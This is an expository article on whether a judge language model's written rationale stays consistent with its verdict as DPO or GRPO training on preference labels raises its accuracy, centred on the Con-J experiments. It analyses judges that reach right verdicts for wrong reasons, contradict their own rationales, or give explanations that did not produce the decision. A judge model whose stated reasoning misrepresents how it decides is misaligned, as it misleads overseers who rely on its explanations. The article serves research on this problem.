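# Whether a judge model's written rationale stays consistent with its verdict as training makes it more accurate

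## Judge models, their rationales and how they are trained

A judge model is a language model that compares two answers to the same question and says which one is better. Developers use judges to evaluate other models and to train them. When a judge's choices serve as rewards in training, papers call the judge a generative reward model. Many judges first write a rationale, which explains the comparison, and then a verdict, which is the choice of answer A or B. Verdict accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human preference label.

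People read the rationale to learn why the judge chose as it did, which only works if the rationale is consistent with the verdict. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* that as training made one judge more accurate, its rationales agreed less with its own verdicts. Researchers still disagree about whether such training generally has this effect and what causes it.

### Preference data and the scalar reward model

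Judges learn from preference data, in which each item has a question, two answers and a label marking the preferred answer. The label usually comes from a person, though developers often mix in labels from AI models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, which is why such data is popular.

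Huang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Think-J* that preference data typically has a binary label showing which answer won, but no record of the thinking behind it. Some datasets, such as HelpSteer3, also include expert annotators' explanations of their choices.

The older way to use this data is the scalar reward model. It is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a question $q$ and an answer $a$ into a single number, $r(q,a)$. The answer with the higher number wins. Training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability that the preferred answer $a^+$ beats the other answer $a^-$:

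$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,a^+) - r(q,a^-)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half.

*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the 2024 paper, illustrates this with a school problem. The task is to find the height of a rectangular prism with a volume of 96 cubic decimeters and a base area of 16 square decimeters. Answer 1 divides the volume by the base area and correctly gets 6 decimeters. Answer 2 sets up the same division but gets 5. In the illustration, the scalar model gives Answer 1 a score of 5 and Answer 2 a score of 1. The formula turns this gap of 4 into a probability of about 98% that Answer 1 is better.

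That verdict is correct, but the scores give a doubtful reader no reasoning to examine. A single score has no meaning on its own, since adding ten to both would leave the probability unchanged. A scalar model can also learn to favor length if longer answers win most of the comparisons in its training data, and its output will look exactly like that of a model that checks the arithmetic.

### The generative judge

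A generative judge answers in words. Ye and colleagues prompt theirs, which they call Con-J, to weigh coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields. For the prism problem the judgment, slightly shortened, looks like this:

```
{"rationale": "Answer 1 provides a complete solution ...
 Answer 2 contains a calculation error.", "better_answer": 1}
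```

A small program then picks out the number in the last field. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, write such a judgment as $J = (r, v)$, with $r$ for the rationale and $v$ for the verdict. (This $r$ is a text, not the score of the scalar model.) A language model produces text from left to right, so the probability of a whole judgment splits into two factors:

$$\pi(r, v \mid x) = \pi(r \mid x)\,\pi(v \mid x, r)$$

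The symbol $\pi$ stands for the judge and $x$ for its input, the question with both answers. The second factor contains $x$ as well as $r$, so the model still has access to the answers, along with the rationale, when it writes the verdict. It may derive the verdict from the rationale, directly from the answers, or from some mixture, and the order of the text does not show which.

Even if a program reads only the last field, the rationale is useful, mainly for checking the judge. A reader can test its claims one at a time, for example by dividing 96 by 16 to confirm that Answer 2 contains an error. Ye and colleagues also see a longer-term use. As AI systems produce work that people cannot easily assess, developers will rely on AI judges, and an explanation that a human or another trusted system can read offers a way to catch the judge's mistakes.

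Some of those mistakes accompany correct verdicts, so accuracy figures don't reveal them. Sun and colleagues give the example of a question about how many hours light needs to travel $7.15 \times 10^{12}$ meters. Response A gives the correct answer, about 6.62 hours, while Response B makes a unit conversion error and gives about five minutes. They sampled two judgments, and both correctly preferred A. In one rationale, the judge identified the conversion error. In the other, it called the five-minute figure factually correct and preferred A largely for its presentation and its use of the customary rounded speed of light.

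### Two ways to train a judge

Two training methods recur in work on generative judges. Both start from model-written judgments and train the judge to favor some of them over others.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs. Rafailov and colleagues designed it for ordinary answers: given a preferred and a dispreferred answer, it raises the probability of the first relative to the second. To train a judge, Ye and colleagues put judgments in the place of answers. They had the untrained model judge each item eight times and compared its verdicts with the label. A judgment $j^+$ with the right verdict became the preferred text, and a judgment $j^-$ with a wrong verdict, or with none, became the dispreferred one. Since all eight attempts sometimes pick the same answer, they also told the model outright which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and had it write a judgment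 to fit. For each pair, training then lowers this loss:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left[\eta \log \frac{\pi(j^+ \mid p)}{\pi_0(j^+ \mid p)} - \eta \log \frac{\pi(j^- \mid p)}{\pi_0(j^- \mid p)}\right]$$

The prompt $p$ holds the instructions, the question and both answers. $\pi$ is the judge in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\eta$ scales how much a shift away from that copy affects the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log \tfrac12$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of $j^+$ and halves that of $j^-$, the loss drops to about 0.63 with $\eta = 0.1$, a common setting. Pairs that the judge still ranks the wrong way round have the largest effect on the training update, and this effect shrinks as the ranking improves.

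Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problem solving, works on groups and generates its material as training goes along. The current judge writes $G$ judgments of the same item. Each gets a reward $R_i$, in the simplest case 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. The method then asks how each judgment did compared with its siblings:

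$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training makes judgments with a positive advantage $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while other terms in the objective keep each step small and the judge near its starting point. If six of eight judgments are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right judgment gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If seven are right, the wrong one gets about −2.65. Questions on which nearly every attempt agrees produce larger advantages, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as one of the method's biases. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the group, however good or bad the rationales are.

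In practice, developers add small terms to the reward. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained its judge with a variant of GRPO on groups of 32, using the 1-or-0 reward and adding half a point for correct formatting or subtracting half a point for faulty formatting. Huang and colleagues trained judges with both DPO and GRPO, and their GRPO reward included a term for how strongly the judge preferred one answer.

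Label-only training, also called "outcome-only supervision", uses a learning signal that depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. Sun and colleagues show that a judge's expected reward under such training equals the total probability it gives to the correct verdict, summed over every rationale it might write. Two judges with equal accuracy therefore earn the same reward, even if one writes careful rationales and the other writes nonsense.

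Training on labels alone also changes rationales. In DPO, $j^+$ is the entire judgment, including the rationale. In GRPO with a single reward per output, every token gets the same advantage, and most of the tokens belong to the rationale. The label therefore determines which judgments to reinforce, but the update changes how the model generates the whole judgment. Much of the later disagreement is about how this indirect pressure affects rationales.

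Both DPO and GRPO can also use a rationale reward, a training signal that depends on the quality of the rationale as well as the verdict. Sun and colleagues build some of their DPO pairs from two judgments with the same correct verdict, and prefer the one with the better-supported rationale. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs GRPO with a reward that multiplies the 1-or-0 score by a measure of how well the judge's reasons match human ones.

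### Three relations under one name

"Consistency" is an overworked word in this literature, and papers that seem to contradict each other are sometimes measuring different things.

Ye and colleagues use it to mean that the rationale favors the same answer as the judge's own verdict. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score this agreement from 1 to 3, with the middle score for rationales that take no clear side. A rationale and verdict can agree even when both are wrong.

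Wang and colleagues use "rationale consistency" to mean reference match, the extent to which a rationale gives the same reasons as a human or reference explanation. *R-Align* (2026) uses the phrase in the same sense, for a check on whether a judge's rationale captures a human expert's core reasons. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user wants short advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100, and the human annotator listed four points that bear on the choice. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both picked the answer the human preferred. The reasons o3 gave covered three of the four points, while those o3-mini gave covered none. Instead, o3-mini praised emoji and labels, and credited the winning answer for saying it kept to the limit, but did not check whether it had. A correct verdict with a rationale that misses the real reason is a case of spurious correctness.

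Causal dependence is harder to detect. It means that the verdict would change if the content of the rationale changed. Reading the rationale can't establish this, because even a fluent explanation may have played no part in producing the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews studies in which language models relied on a hidden cue to reach an answer, then wrote out reasoning that didn't mention it. Testing for causal dependence requires altering the rationale while keeping the question and answers fixed, then having the judge write its verdict again.

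*JPO* (2026), a paper on predicting criminal judgments, reports a similar measure that can be mistaken for this test. Its "counterfactual consistency" is the rate at which a model's output changes as the law would require after experts edit one decisive fact of the case. This shows sensitivity to the facts, but not that the written reasoning caused the change, since the model could have responded to the new fact directly. Xu and colleagues use "consistency" to mean that a judge picks the same answer when the two answers swap places, which does not involve the rationale.

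An invented judgment shows how far the three main relations can come apart. The question asks for an explanation, in at most 50 words, of why the sky is blue. Answer A is correct and has 45 words. Answer B is correct and has 120. The human label is A, and the human's reason is that B breaks the limit. Four judges return these judgments, and an experimenter then swaps the letters A and B in each rationale and has the judge write its verdict again:

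| Rationale | Verdict | Verdict after the swap | Agreement | Reference match | Causal dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A is better organized." | A | A | yes | no | no |
| "A is better organized." | A | B | yes | no | yes |
| "B exceeds the word limit." | B | B | no | yes | no |
| "B exceeds the word limit." | B | A | no | yes | yes |

The first two judges' outputs look identical, and both judges are spuriously correct. Correcting the second judge's reasoning could change its verdicts, but the first would still choose A whatever its rationale said. The judge in the last row finds the right reason, and its verdict depends on its rationale, but it chooses the response the rationale argues against, as a judge might if it had confused the two labels.

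Each relation is useful for a different purpose when checking a judge. If a rationale argues for the answer that the verdict rejected, a reader can tell that at least one of the two is wrong. Detecting low reference match requires a human explanation for comparison, and even then a mismatch may only mean that the judge found a different valid reason. Causal dependence matters most to anyone who hopes to improve a judge by correcting its reasoning, but the usual measures of rationale quality do not test for it. Sun and colleagues test their rationales in several ways, including by editing the answers being compared, but say that none of these tests establishes that the rationales reflect how the model actually decides.

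## The 2024 experiment that found falling consistency

Ye and colleagues set out to train a judge from preference labels alone, without example judgments written by a stronger model such as GPT-4. They built their judge, Con-J, from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an openly available Alibaba model with about seven billion parameters. Most of their paper is about accuracy and resistance to biased data. The 2024 version reports in one short passage that agreement fell during training. The 2025 conference version repeats this finding and adds human grading and a small follow-up experiment, which make it much easier to interpret.

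### Making the training pairs

The preference data came from the team's own commercial collection. About 120,000 comparisons covered creative writing, such as poems and headlines. About 50,000 more covered mathematics, mainly at middle and high school level, and a similar number covered code. For each comparison, one person chose the better answer and a second person checked the choice.

The eight sampled judgments for each item gave up to four training pairs. The truthful and false hints, which Ye and colleagues call hint-driven sampling, added one more pair, even when all eight verdicts were the same. For the prism problem, one prompt would contain the hint that 6 decimeters is the better answer and an instruction to write a rationale. A second prompt would contain the hint that 5 decimeters is better, so the model would have to argue for a wrong answer. The training prompt omits the hint,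 so Con-J learns from these texts as if they were ordinary responses to the question and the two answers.

When the model's answer to a hint was not valid JSON, the researchers asked it for only a rationale and pasted the reply into a template with the verdict already filled in. As a result, the model wrote the rationale but not the verdict in some of the training texts.

Because the sorting went by the label alone, a muddled rationale could become part of a preferred text if the right number followed it, and a sharp one could be dispreferred if the number was wrong. The rationale itself could affect the sorting only through its length. The team capped each judgment at 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and counted it as a failure if it hit the cap before reaching a verdict. They kept this rule because Con-J's outputs grew longer and longer during training without it.

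Training combined the DPO loss with a small amount of ordinary supervised learning on the preferred judgments:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(j^+ \mid p), \qquad \alpha = 10^{-6}$$

DPO rewards only the gap between the two judgments, so it can lower the probability of both as long as the dispreferred one falls further. The supervised term counteracts this by raising the probability of $j^+$ directly. Its weight is so small that a judgment with a log probability of −100 adds only 0.0001 to a loss that starts near 0.69. The researchers kept it small because all preferred judgments share one JSON template, and they worried that a larger weight would raise the probability of these judgments too quickly and damage the judge. Even so, removing the term cut accuracy in mathematics from 85.0% to 81.3%, though it made almost no difference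 in the other two domains.

### Gains in accuracy

The table gives verdict accuracy in percent on held-out items.

| Judge | Creation | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Supervised training on right judgments only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hint-driven sampling | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scalar reward model, same data | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
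| GPT-4o | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

On creative writing the untrained model did little better than a coin toss, and Con-J gained almost 19 points. In mathematics it gained more than 21. A scalar model trained on the same data was about as accurate in mathematics and code, so the main advantage of Con-J there is that it explains itself. (A variant that gave verdicts with no rationale also did about as well.)

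Training the model to imitate right judgments, without showing it wrong ones, barely helped. Ye and colleagues offer a plausible reason. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" is the right judgment for some items, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is right for others. A model that only imitates can learn the shared wording without learning when each version applies. DPO trains the model to prefer the right version over the wrong one on the same item, so the model has to learn what distinguishes them.

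### Grading the rationales

The team tested rationales only in mathematics, where they considered quality easier to judge objectively. They saved copies of Con-J, called checkpoints, during training. The 2024 version used five, after 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 50,000 pairs. The 2025 version used six, doubling each time from 2,000 to 64,000.

GPT-4o then graded the checkpoint's judgment, given the question and both answers. It labelled the verdict correct or incorrect and gave the rationale two scores. The correctness score, from 1 to 5, covered factual errors and the quality of the analysis. The consistency score, from 1 to 3, measured how well the rationale agreed with the verdict.

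The wording of the second scale changed between versions. In 2024, a rationale scored 3 if its "emotional tone" was consistent with the verdict, 2 if it had no clear tone, and 1 if its tone was inconsistent with the verdict. This is an odd standard for mathematics, where a rationale such as "Answer 2 contains a calculation error" supports a verdict for Answer 1 but has no clear emotional tone. The 2025 wording replaced tone with the rationale's "sentiment or attitude" toward either answer, which is closer to measuring which answer the rationale favors, as the team evidently intended. The new instructions also mention a coherent logical connection between rationale and verdict, but the descriptions of the three scores still refer only to attitude, so a rationale can get full marks by praising the chosen answer for an irrelevant reason.

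Before analyzing the scores, the researchers dropped every item on which GPT-4o's view of the verdict conflicted with the human label, since those questions might be too hard for it to grade. GPT-4o matched the label on about three-quarters of the Math items when it judged them itself, so the rule may have removed a substantial share of the test. The removed items were probably the harder ones, on which Con-J's rationales would also have been weakest. The rule also keeps items on which GPT-4o and the label are both wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what the date was 30 days before August 12, 2021. Con-J preferred July 13, which is right, but the paper marks this verdict as incorrect, and GPT-4o gave the rationale only 2 out of 5 for correctness.

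On the remaining items, correctness rose but consistency fell as Con-J trained on more pairs and became more accurate. Ye and colleagues reported this pattern in 2024, and it held in the 2025 version, which reworded the scale and added a checkpoint.

### How far agreement fell

The text on the checkpoint test gives only the direction of the change. The best evidence for its size is the human grading in the 2025 version, in which six graduate students scored judgments on 100 randomly chosen Math items. Three students scored each item, and each item had one judgment from the trained Con-J and one from the untrained model, in random order.

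Mean correctness rose from 2.95 for the untrained model to 3.47 for Con-J, while mean consistency fell from 2.91 to 2.87. Ye and colleagues call the first difference significant and the second slight, which seems fair. A gap of 0.04 over 100 judgments would result if all three graders had lowered four judgments from a 3 to a 2. A mean of 2.91 implies that between 4.5% of ratings (if the low ones were all 1s) and 9% (if they were all 2s) fell short of full marks. For 2.87 the range is 6.5% to 13%, so the large majority of rationales still agreed with their verdicts after training.

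The untrained model's agreement score was also so close to the maximum of 3 that it had very little room to improve. Correctness started near the middle of its scale, so the comparison between the two is somewhat uneven.

GPT-4o's scores may understate the fall in consistency. The researchers looked at the judgments where GPT-4o and the students disagreed about consistency, and GPT-4o had given the higher score in all of them. For instance, it was lenient toward a rationale that praised "the answer" for its clear calculation without indicating which answer. If such rationales became more common with training, GPT-4o's scores would have missed part of the fall.

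### What the low-scoring rationales look like

The best-known example in the paper is a word problem about soldiers who have to build a 2,000-meter line. They average 350 meters a day for three days, and the question is how much they must build per day in the remaining two. They have finished 1,050 meters, which leaves 950, or 475 a day. Answer 2 correctly gives 475. Answer 1 sets up the same expression but miscalculates the remainder as 1,400 meters and arrives at 700 a day.

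Con-J correctly chose Answer 2. However, its rationale described Answer 1 as "straightforward and accurate" and Answer 2 as a slightly simplified expression with a correct result, although the two results cannot both be right. The rationale did not mention the arithmetic error, which is the only thing that matters for the verdict.

In the 2024 version, this judgment has a consistency score of 1, which means the rationale conflicts with the verdict. In the 2025 version, the same rationale and verdict have a score of 2, which means the rationale takes no clear side. The 2 is easier to defend because the rationale praises both answers. Whether the new wording or variation in GPT-4o's grading caused the change, a shift of half the scale on identical text is a reason for caution about small differences in the averages.

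A programming example comes closer to a real contradiction. The task is to reverse a list of planets and put the names in lower case. Answer 1 defines a function for each step but applies them separately, so it prints a reversed list with capitals and then a lower-case list in the original order. Answer 2 applies both steps to the same list. Con-J wrote that Answer 1 was clearer and more modular, and that Answer 2 was more concise and "accurately meets the question's requirements". It then chose Answer 1, even though its rationale gave a good reason to choose Answer 2. Both versions of the paper give this example a consistency score of 1.

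Even the paper's example of good agreement appears to contain an error. The question is about the range of a sigmoid node, a component of neural networks whose output lies between 0 and 1. Con-J's rationale correctly faults Answer 1 for giving a lower limit of −1, and GPT-4o awarded full marks on both scales. However, the table lists the verdict as Answer 1 and marks it correct, which is almost certainly a misprint for Answer 2. If the verdict really was Answer 1, it contradicted the rationale despite the perfect consistency score.

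The graders' comments suggest that the soldiers case is more typical than the planets case. They found that in low-scoring judgments, Con-J mostly avoided taking a position. It might not indicate which answer it was describing, or it might list a weakness of each and stop there. Its verdicts were also least reliable in these judgments. Among judgments that GPT-4o scored 1 or 2 for consistency, 59.9% of verdicts were correct, compared with 85.0% overall.

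Ye and colleagues conclude that Con-J tends to write noncommittal rationales when a question is beyond its ability. They add that this might not be bad, because people could use vague rationales to identify which verdicts to check. A future judge might learn to write that a case is difficult and that it can offer only some analysis. A judge that is vague on hard questions is much less alarming than one that routinely argues for one answer and picks the other.

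Difficulty does not explain the trend, though. Con-J's error rate in mathematics fell from 36.6% to 15.0%, so fewer questions were beyond it by the end of training. If difficulty alone made its rationales vague, agreement should have gone up. Training may have taught Con-J to pick the right answer on some hard items without teaching it to explain why. Or it may have made Con-J's rationales more even-handed, whichever answer it was about to choose. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

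### Lending the rationales to a weaker judge

The rationales became more useful over the same period. Ye and colleagues used the untrained model as a weak judge and put rationales from the trained checkpoints into its prompt. This made its verdicts more accurate, and rationales from stronger checkpoints helped more. Rationales from GPT-4o helped about as much as those from the strongest checkpoint.

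This fits the rise in correctness scores and is compatible with a small drop in agreement. If nine in ten rationales take a side and those improve, the rationales will help a judge more on average, even if the tenth becomes vaguer. However, the test can't show that the reasons improved. A rationale that only states that Answer 1 is correct will help a weak judge whenever that is true, and a more accurate checkpoint will be right more often. The test also doesn't show that Con-J relied on the rationale for its own verdict, because a different judge was given the rationales.

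### The suspected cause

The authors explain the falling agreement in one sentence, which begins "We suspect". They reason that preference data supervises only the binary choice and so "enhances Con-J's binary prediction ability more than its reasoning ability". The 2024 wording was a little narrower, attributing the inconsistency to a more pronounced improvement in the verdicts without mentioning reasoning ability. In their March 2025 conference slides, they said only that rationales "may not be consistent with the final prediction" and did not mention a decline.

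Nothing in the 2024 version tests the suspicion, but a pilot experiment in the 2025 version comes close. The researchers drew 12,000 training pairs from the Math data and had GPT-4o grade the preferred judgment in each. They kept the 9,050 pairs in which GPT-4o also considered the preferred judgment's verdict correct. Of these, 5,869 had perfect scores for both correctness and consistency, and 3,181 did not. The researchers cut the first group to the size of the second and trained a separate judge on each. The table compares the results with those of the untrained model, whose accuracy comes from the main experiment.

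| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Correctness (1–5) | Consistency (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.4% | 4.145 | 2.90 |
| Trained on lower-scoring rationales | 64.3% | 4.15 | 2.87 |
| Trained on top-scoring rationales | 67.6% | 4.25 | 2.85 |

Better rationales in the training data led to better verdicts and slightly more correct rationales, but did not improve agreement between the two. The judge trained only on preferred judgments with perfect consistency scores had the lowest average agreement of the three, though the gaps are too small to rank the judges.

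This counts against one simple explanation, that Con-J becomes less consistent because it copies inconsistent judgments that happened to have the right verdict. The pilot removed those judgments, and agreement still did not recover. The team's broader suspicion could still be right, because they filtered only the preferred side of each pair, and DPO learns from the difference between the two sides. If the dispreferred judgment argues clearly for the wrong answer and then picks it, both judgments are equally consistent and the label still determines which is preferred. Such a pair does not train Con-J to make its rationale and verdict agree.

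Other parts of the training method may also have contributed. The researchers trained Con-J on rationales written to support a given verdict, some of them paired with a verdict from a template, and the length cap penalized long judgments. They also trained versions without hint-driven sampling and without DPO, but reported only the accuracy of those versions' verdicts, not how well the rationales agreed with them. It is therefore unclear whether the fall comes from label-only training in general or from something particular to Con-J.

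The evidence is also narrow because it comes from a single seven-billion-parameter base model and a single subject, and the checkpoints are successive stages of training rather than independent repetitions. The team released a version of Con-J, but the model card for *Con-J-Qwen2-7B* lists Skywork, a public preference dataset, as its training data. Grading that model's rationales would show whether the same training method lowers agreement on different data, but would not recheck the Math checkpoints that produced the original result.

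## The view that training on the label alone separates rationale from verdict

Ye and colleagues suspected that Con-J's rationales drifted from its verdicts because the training data supervised only the verdicts, but they did not develop the argument. Several papers from 2026 supply parts of it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* makes the strongest claim, that judges show "deceptive alignment" because developers train them for accurate verdicts. Here the phrase means only that a judge picks the right answer for the wrong reasons, not that it feigns its developers' goals during training, which is the usual meaning.

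Some parts of the argument imply that rationales will contradict verdicts. Others imply only that rationales will get worse, which could happen even if every rationale still supports its verdict.

### What the reward leaves open

Label-only training gives equally accurate judges the same expected reward, as Sun and colleagues show. Writing out that reward shows why. Here $v$ is the verdict, $v^*$ is the label, and $\mathbf{1}[v = v^*]$ is the usual 1-or-0 reward:

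$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_r \pi(r \mid x) \sum_v \pi(v \mid x, r)\,\mathbf{1}[v = v^*] = \sum_r \pi(r \mid x)\,\pi(v^* \mid x, r) = \pi(v^* \mid x)$$

The rationale $r$ drops out in the last step because summing over all rationales leaves only the overall probability of the correct verdict. Three hypothetical judges illustrate how much rationales can differ when the expected reward is the same. Answer A is correct, and all three judges choose it 85% of the time.

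| Judge | Rationale favors A | How the verdict comes about | Expected reward | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85% of the time | always follows the rationale | 0.85 | 100% |
| Second | 50% of the time | A in 85% of cases, whatever the rationale | 0.85 | 50% |
| Third | never | A in 85% of cases | 0.85 | 15% |

The reward doesn't favor either the first or the third judge over the other, so a judge that starts out like the first could stay that way.

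An idealized calculation suggests that it would. DPO and GRPO both hold the judge near its starting model $\pi_0$. If $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away, the judge with the best balance of reward and penalty has a known form, which Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO:

$$\pi^*(r, v \mid x) \propto \pi_0(r, v \mid x)\, e^{R(v)/\eta}$$

Since $R$ depends only on the verdict, the exponential multiplies every judgment with the right verdict by the same factor. Right verdicts become more common, but the mix of rationales given with them stays the same as in the starting model.

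As an invented example, suppose that all items are alike and that the starting model's rationales agree with 97% of its right verdicts and 94% of its wrong ones. If training raises accuracy from 63% to 85%, agreement rises from 95.9% to 96.6%. This change is small and in the opposite direction from Con-J's.

Real training falls short of this ideal because the same weights produce every part of every judgment and the model learns from a small sample of judgments. Rewarding only the label permits the rationale and verdict to disagree but does not by itself cause disagreement. If they agree less often after training, the cause must be the shared weights, the small sample, or the way the developers made the training data, unless the starting model's rationales already matched its verdicts less often when the verdicts were correct.

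### What unbalanced improvement implies

In the 2024 version of their paper, Ye and colleagues wrote that the improvements in Con-J's verdicts and rationales "may not be balanced". This claim can be stated exactly with a little probability.

Assume that every rationale favors one of the two answers. Let $p$ be the share of rationales that favor the right answer, $q$ the share of verdicts that are right, and $s$ the share of judgments in which both are right. With only two answers, rationale and verdict agree when both are right or both are wrong:

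$$\text{agreement} = s + (1 - p - q + s) = 1 - p - q + 2s$$

Both can be right no more often than the less accurate of the two, so $s$ is at most the smaller of $p$ and $q$. This gives an upper limit:

$$\text{agreement} \le 1 - |q - p|$$

Disagreement is at least as large as the gap between $p$ and $q$. The numbers below are hypothetical and illustrate the formula.

| Rationales right ($p$) | Verdicts right ($q$) | Highest possible agreement | Agreement if independent | Lowest possible agreement |
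|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 100% | 52% | 20% |
| 70% | 85% | 85% | 64% | 55% |
| 85% | 85% | 100% | 74.5% | 70% |

For a judge in the first row, the rationale can match the verdict every time. If training moves the judge to the second row, its rationales and verdicts both improve, but they must now disagree in at least 15% of its judgments. The pattern Ye and colleagues described can therefore occur without the rationales getting worse.

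The independence column shows a limit of the argument. If the verdict were independent of the rationale, the same unbalanced improvement would raise agreement from 52% to 64%, because two things that are both usually right will usually agree. Unbalanced improvement forces agreement down only when agreement starts near its upper limit. Con-J's agreement did start there, and it fell so little that a gap of a few points between $p$ and $q$ would explain the drop.

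The assumption that every rationale takes a side is a bigger problem, since Con-J's low-scoring rationales often praised both answers. If 10% of rationales take no side and these count as failures to agree, agreement can't exceed 90%. Agreement can then fall because the judge has become vaguer, even if no rationale contradicts its verdict. Unbalanced improvement might still be the cause, if the judge has learned to pick answers that it can't explain, but the size of the fall would no longer indicate the gap between $p$ and $q$.

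Verdicts may improve faster than rationales because the judge can still read both answers when it writes its verdict, and can learn to reach the verdict directly from them. Con-J was about as accurate without rationales. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers often already contain the step-by-step reasoning that a rationale would otherwise supply.

### Two ways to gain accuracy

The bound does not explain why training would open a gap between the two. For that, it helps to split the verdicts by what came before them. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right verdict after a rationale that favors the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance of a right verdict after a rationale that favors the wrong one. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the weight in Con-J's training loss.) Then:

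$$q = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta \qquad\qquad \text{agreement} = p\alpha + (1-p)(1-\beta)$$

Take a judge that always follows its rationale, so that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and whose rationales favor the right answer 70% of the time. Its accuracy is 70% and its agreement 100%. It can reach 85% accuracy in two ways:

- Its rationales improve until 85% of them favor the right answer. Agreement stays at 100%.
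- Its rationales stay as they are, but the judge learns to override half of the bad ones, which raises $\beta$ to 0.5. Agreement drops to 85%.

Both earn the same reward. In the second case, each point of accuracy costs a point of agreement.

Label-only training also encourages the judge to contradict its own rationale, because when the rationale supports the wrong answer, only a contradictory verdict earns the reward. DPO has the same effect if the contradictory judgment is the preferred text in a pair. Of the mechanisms in this debate, this one gives the most direct reason to expect agreement between rationale and verdict to fall.

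This separation can also reinforce itself. On average, a rationale for the right answer receives $\alpha - \beta$ more reward than a rationale for the wrong one. In the example, overriding half of the bad rationales cuts this difference from 1 to 0.5. If the judge learned to override all of them, a good rationale would receive no more reward than a bad one, and the label would provide no training signal for improving the rationale.

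*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of gap, between correct and incorrect reasoning, to argue that GRPO favors correct reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a similar condition in words. It trains a judge to label each step of a solution and the solution as a whole, but rewards only the overall label. The paper argues that this selects for more faithful checking of the steps when getting the overall label right depends on that checking. This condition holds less well for a judge that can override its own bad reasoning.

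To improve its accuracy by overriding its rationales, the judge has to tell good rationales from bad ones when it writes the verdict. If it contradicted a random 20% of its rationales, its accuracy would fall from 70% to 62%. Overriding can therefore help only if the judge can get information from the answers that it did not put into the rationale.

### One reward for every token

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, write out the usual GRPO setup for judges, in which every token of a judgment receives the same advantage. Leaving aside the terms that limit the size of each step, judgment $i$ changes the model in this direction:

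$$\hat{A}_i \left[ \nabla \log \pi(r_i \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(v_i \mid x, r_i) \right]$$

The first term makes the rationale more or less likely, and the second does the same for the verdict given that rationale. The same number, $\hat{A}_i$, multiplies both terms.

Suppose again that six of eight judgments have the right verdict, so each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73. If one of the six argues for the wrong answer but then picks the right one, training reinforces both the bad argument and the contradiction. If one of the other two gives a sound analysis but then names the wrong letter, training discourages the sound analysis three times as strongly as it reinforces the bad argument in the first case.

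When a rationale and its verdict share one reward, training sometimes reinforces a bad rationale because the verdict was right, but much of this error averages out over many samples. Suppose half of a judge's rationales favor the right answer and lead to the right verdict 90% of the time, while the other half favor the wrong answer and lead to the right verdict 30% of the time. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.6. The good rationales average 0.3 more than that and the bad ones 0.3 less, so training discourages the bad ones overall, even though it reinforces them three times in ten. Sharing one reward therefore mainly adds noise, as long as good rationales lead to right verdicts more often than bad ones do.

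The noise can be considerable, though. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, studied it for models that write out a "thought" before an answer. Standard GRPO scores each thought on the single answer that happened to follow it. They show that sampling more thoughts does not solve the problem. As the number of thoughts grows, the variance in the estimated advantage of thought $i$ approaches

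$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{M\,\sigma_\pi^2}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance in reward among answers that follow the same thought, $\sigma_\pi^2$ is the variance in average reward between thoughts, and $M$ is the number of answers sampled per thought. Standard GRPO has $M = 1$. The formula is a first-order approximation, but the point is intuitive: a second thought reveals little about whether the first one was any good, while a second answer to the first thought reveals more.

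On math problems, researchers kept each thought fixed and sampled four completions. The variation in reward was 38.5% of the maximum possible for a right-or-wrong reward, so the same thought quite often led to both right and wrong answers. The completions included a worked solution as well as the final answer, which leaves more room for error than when a judge only names A or B.

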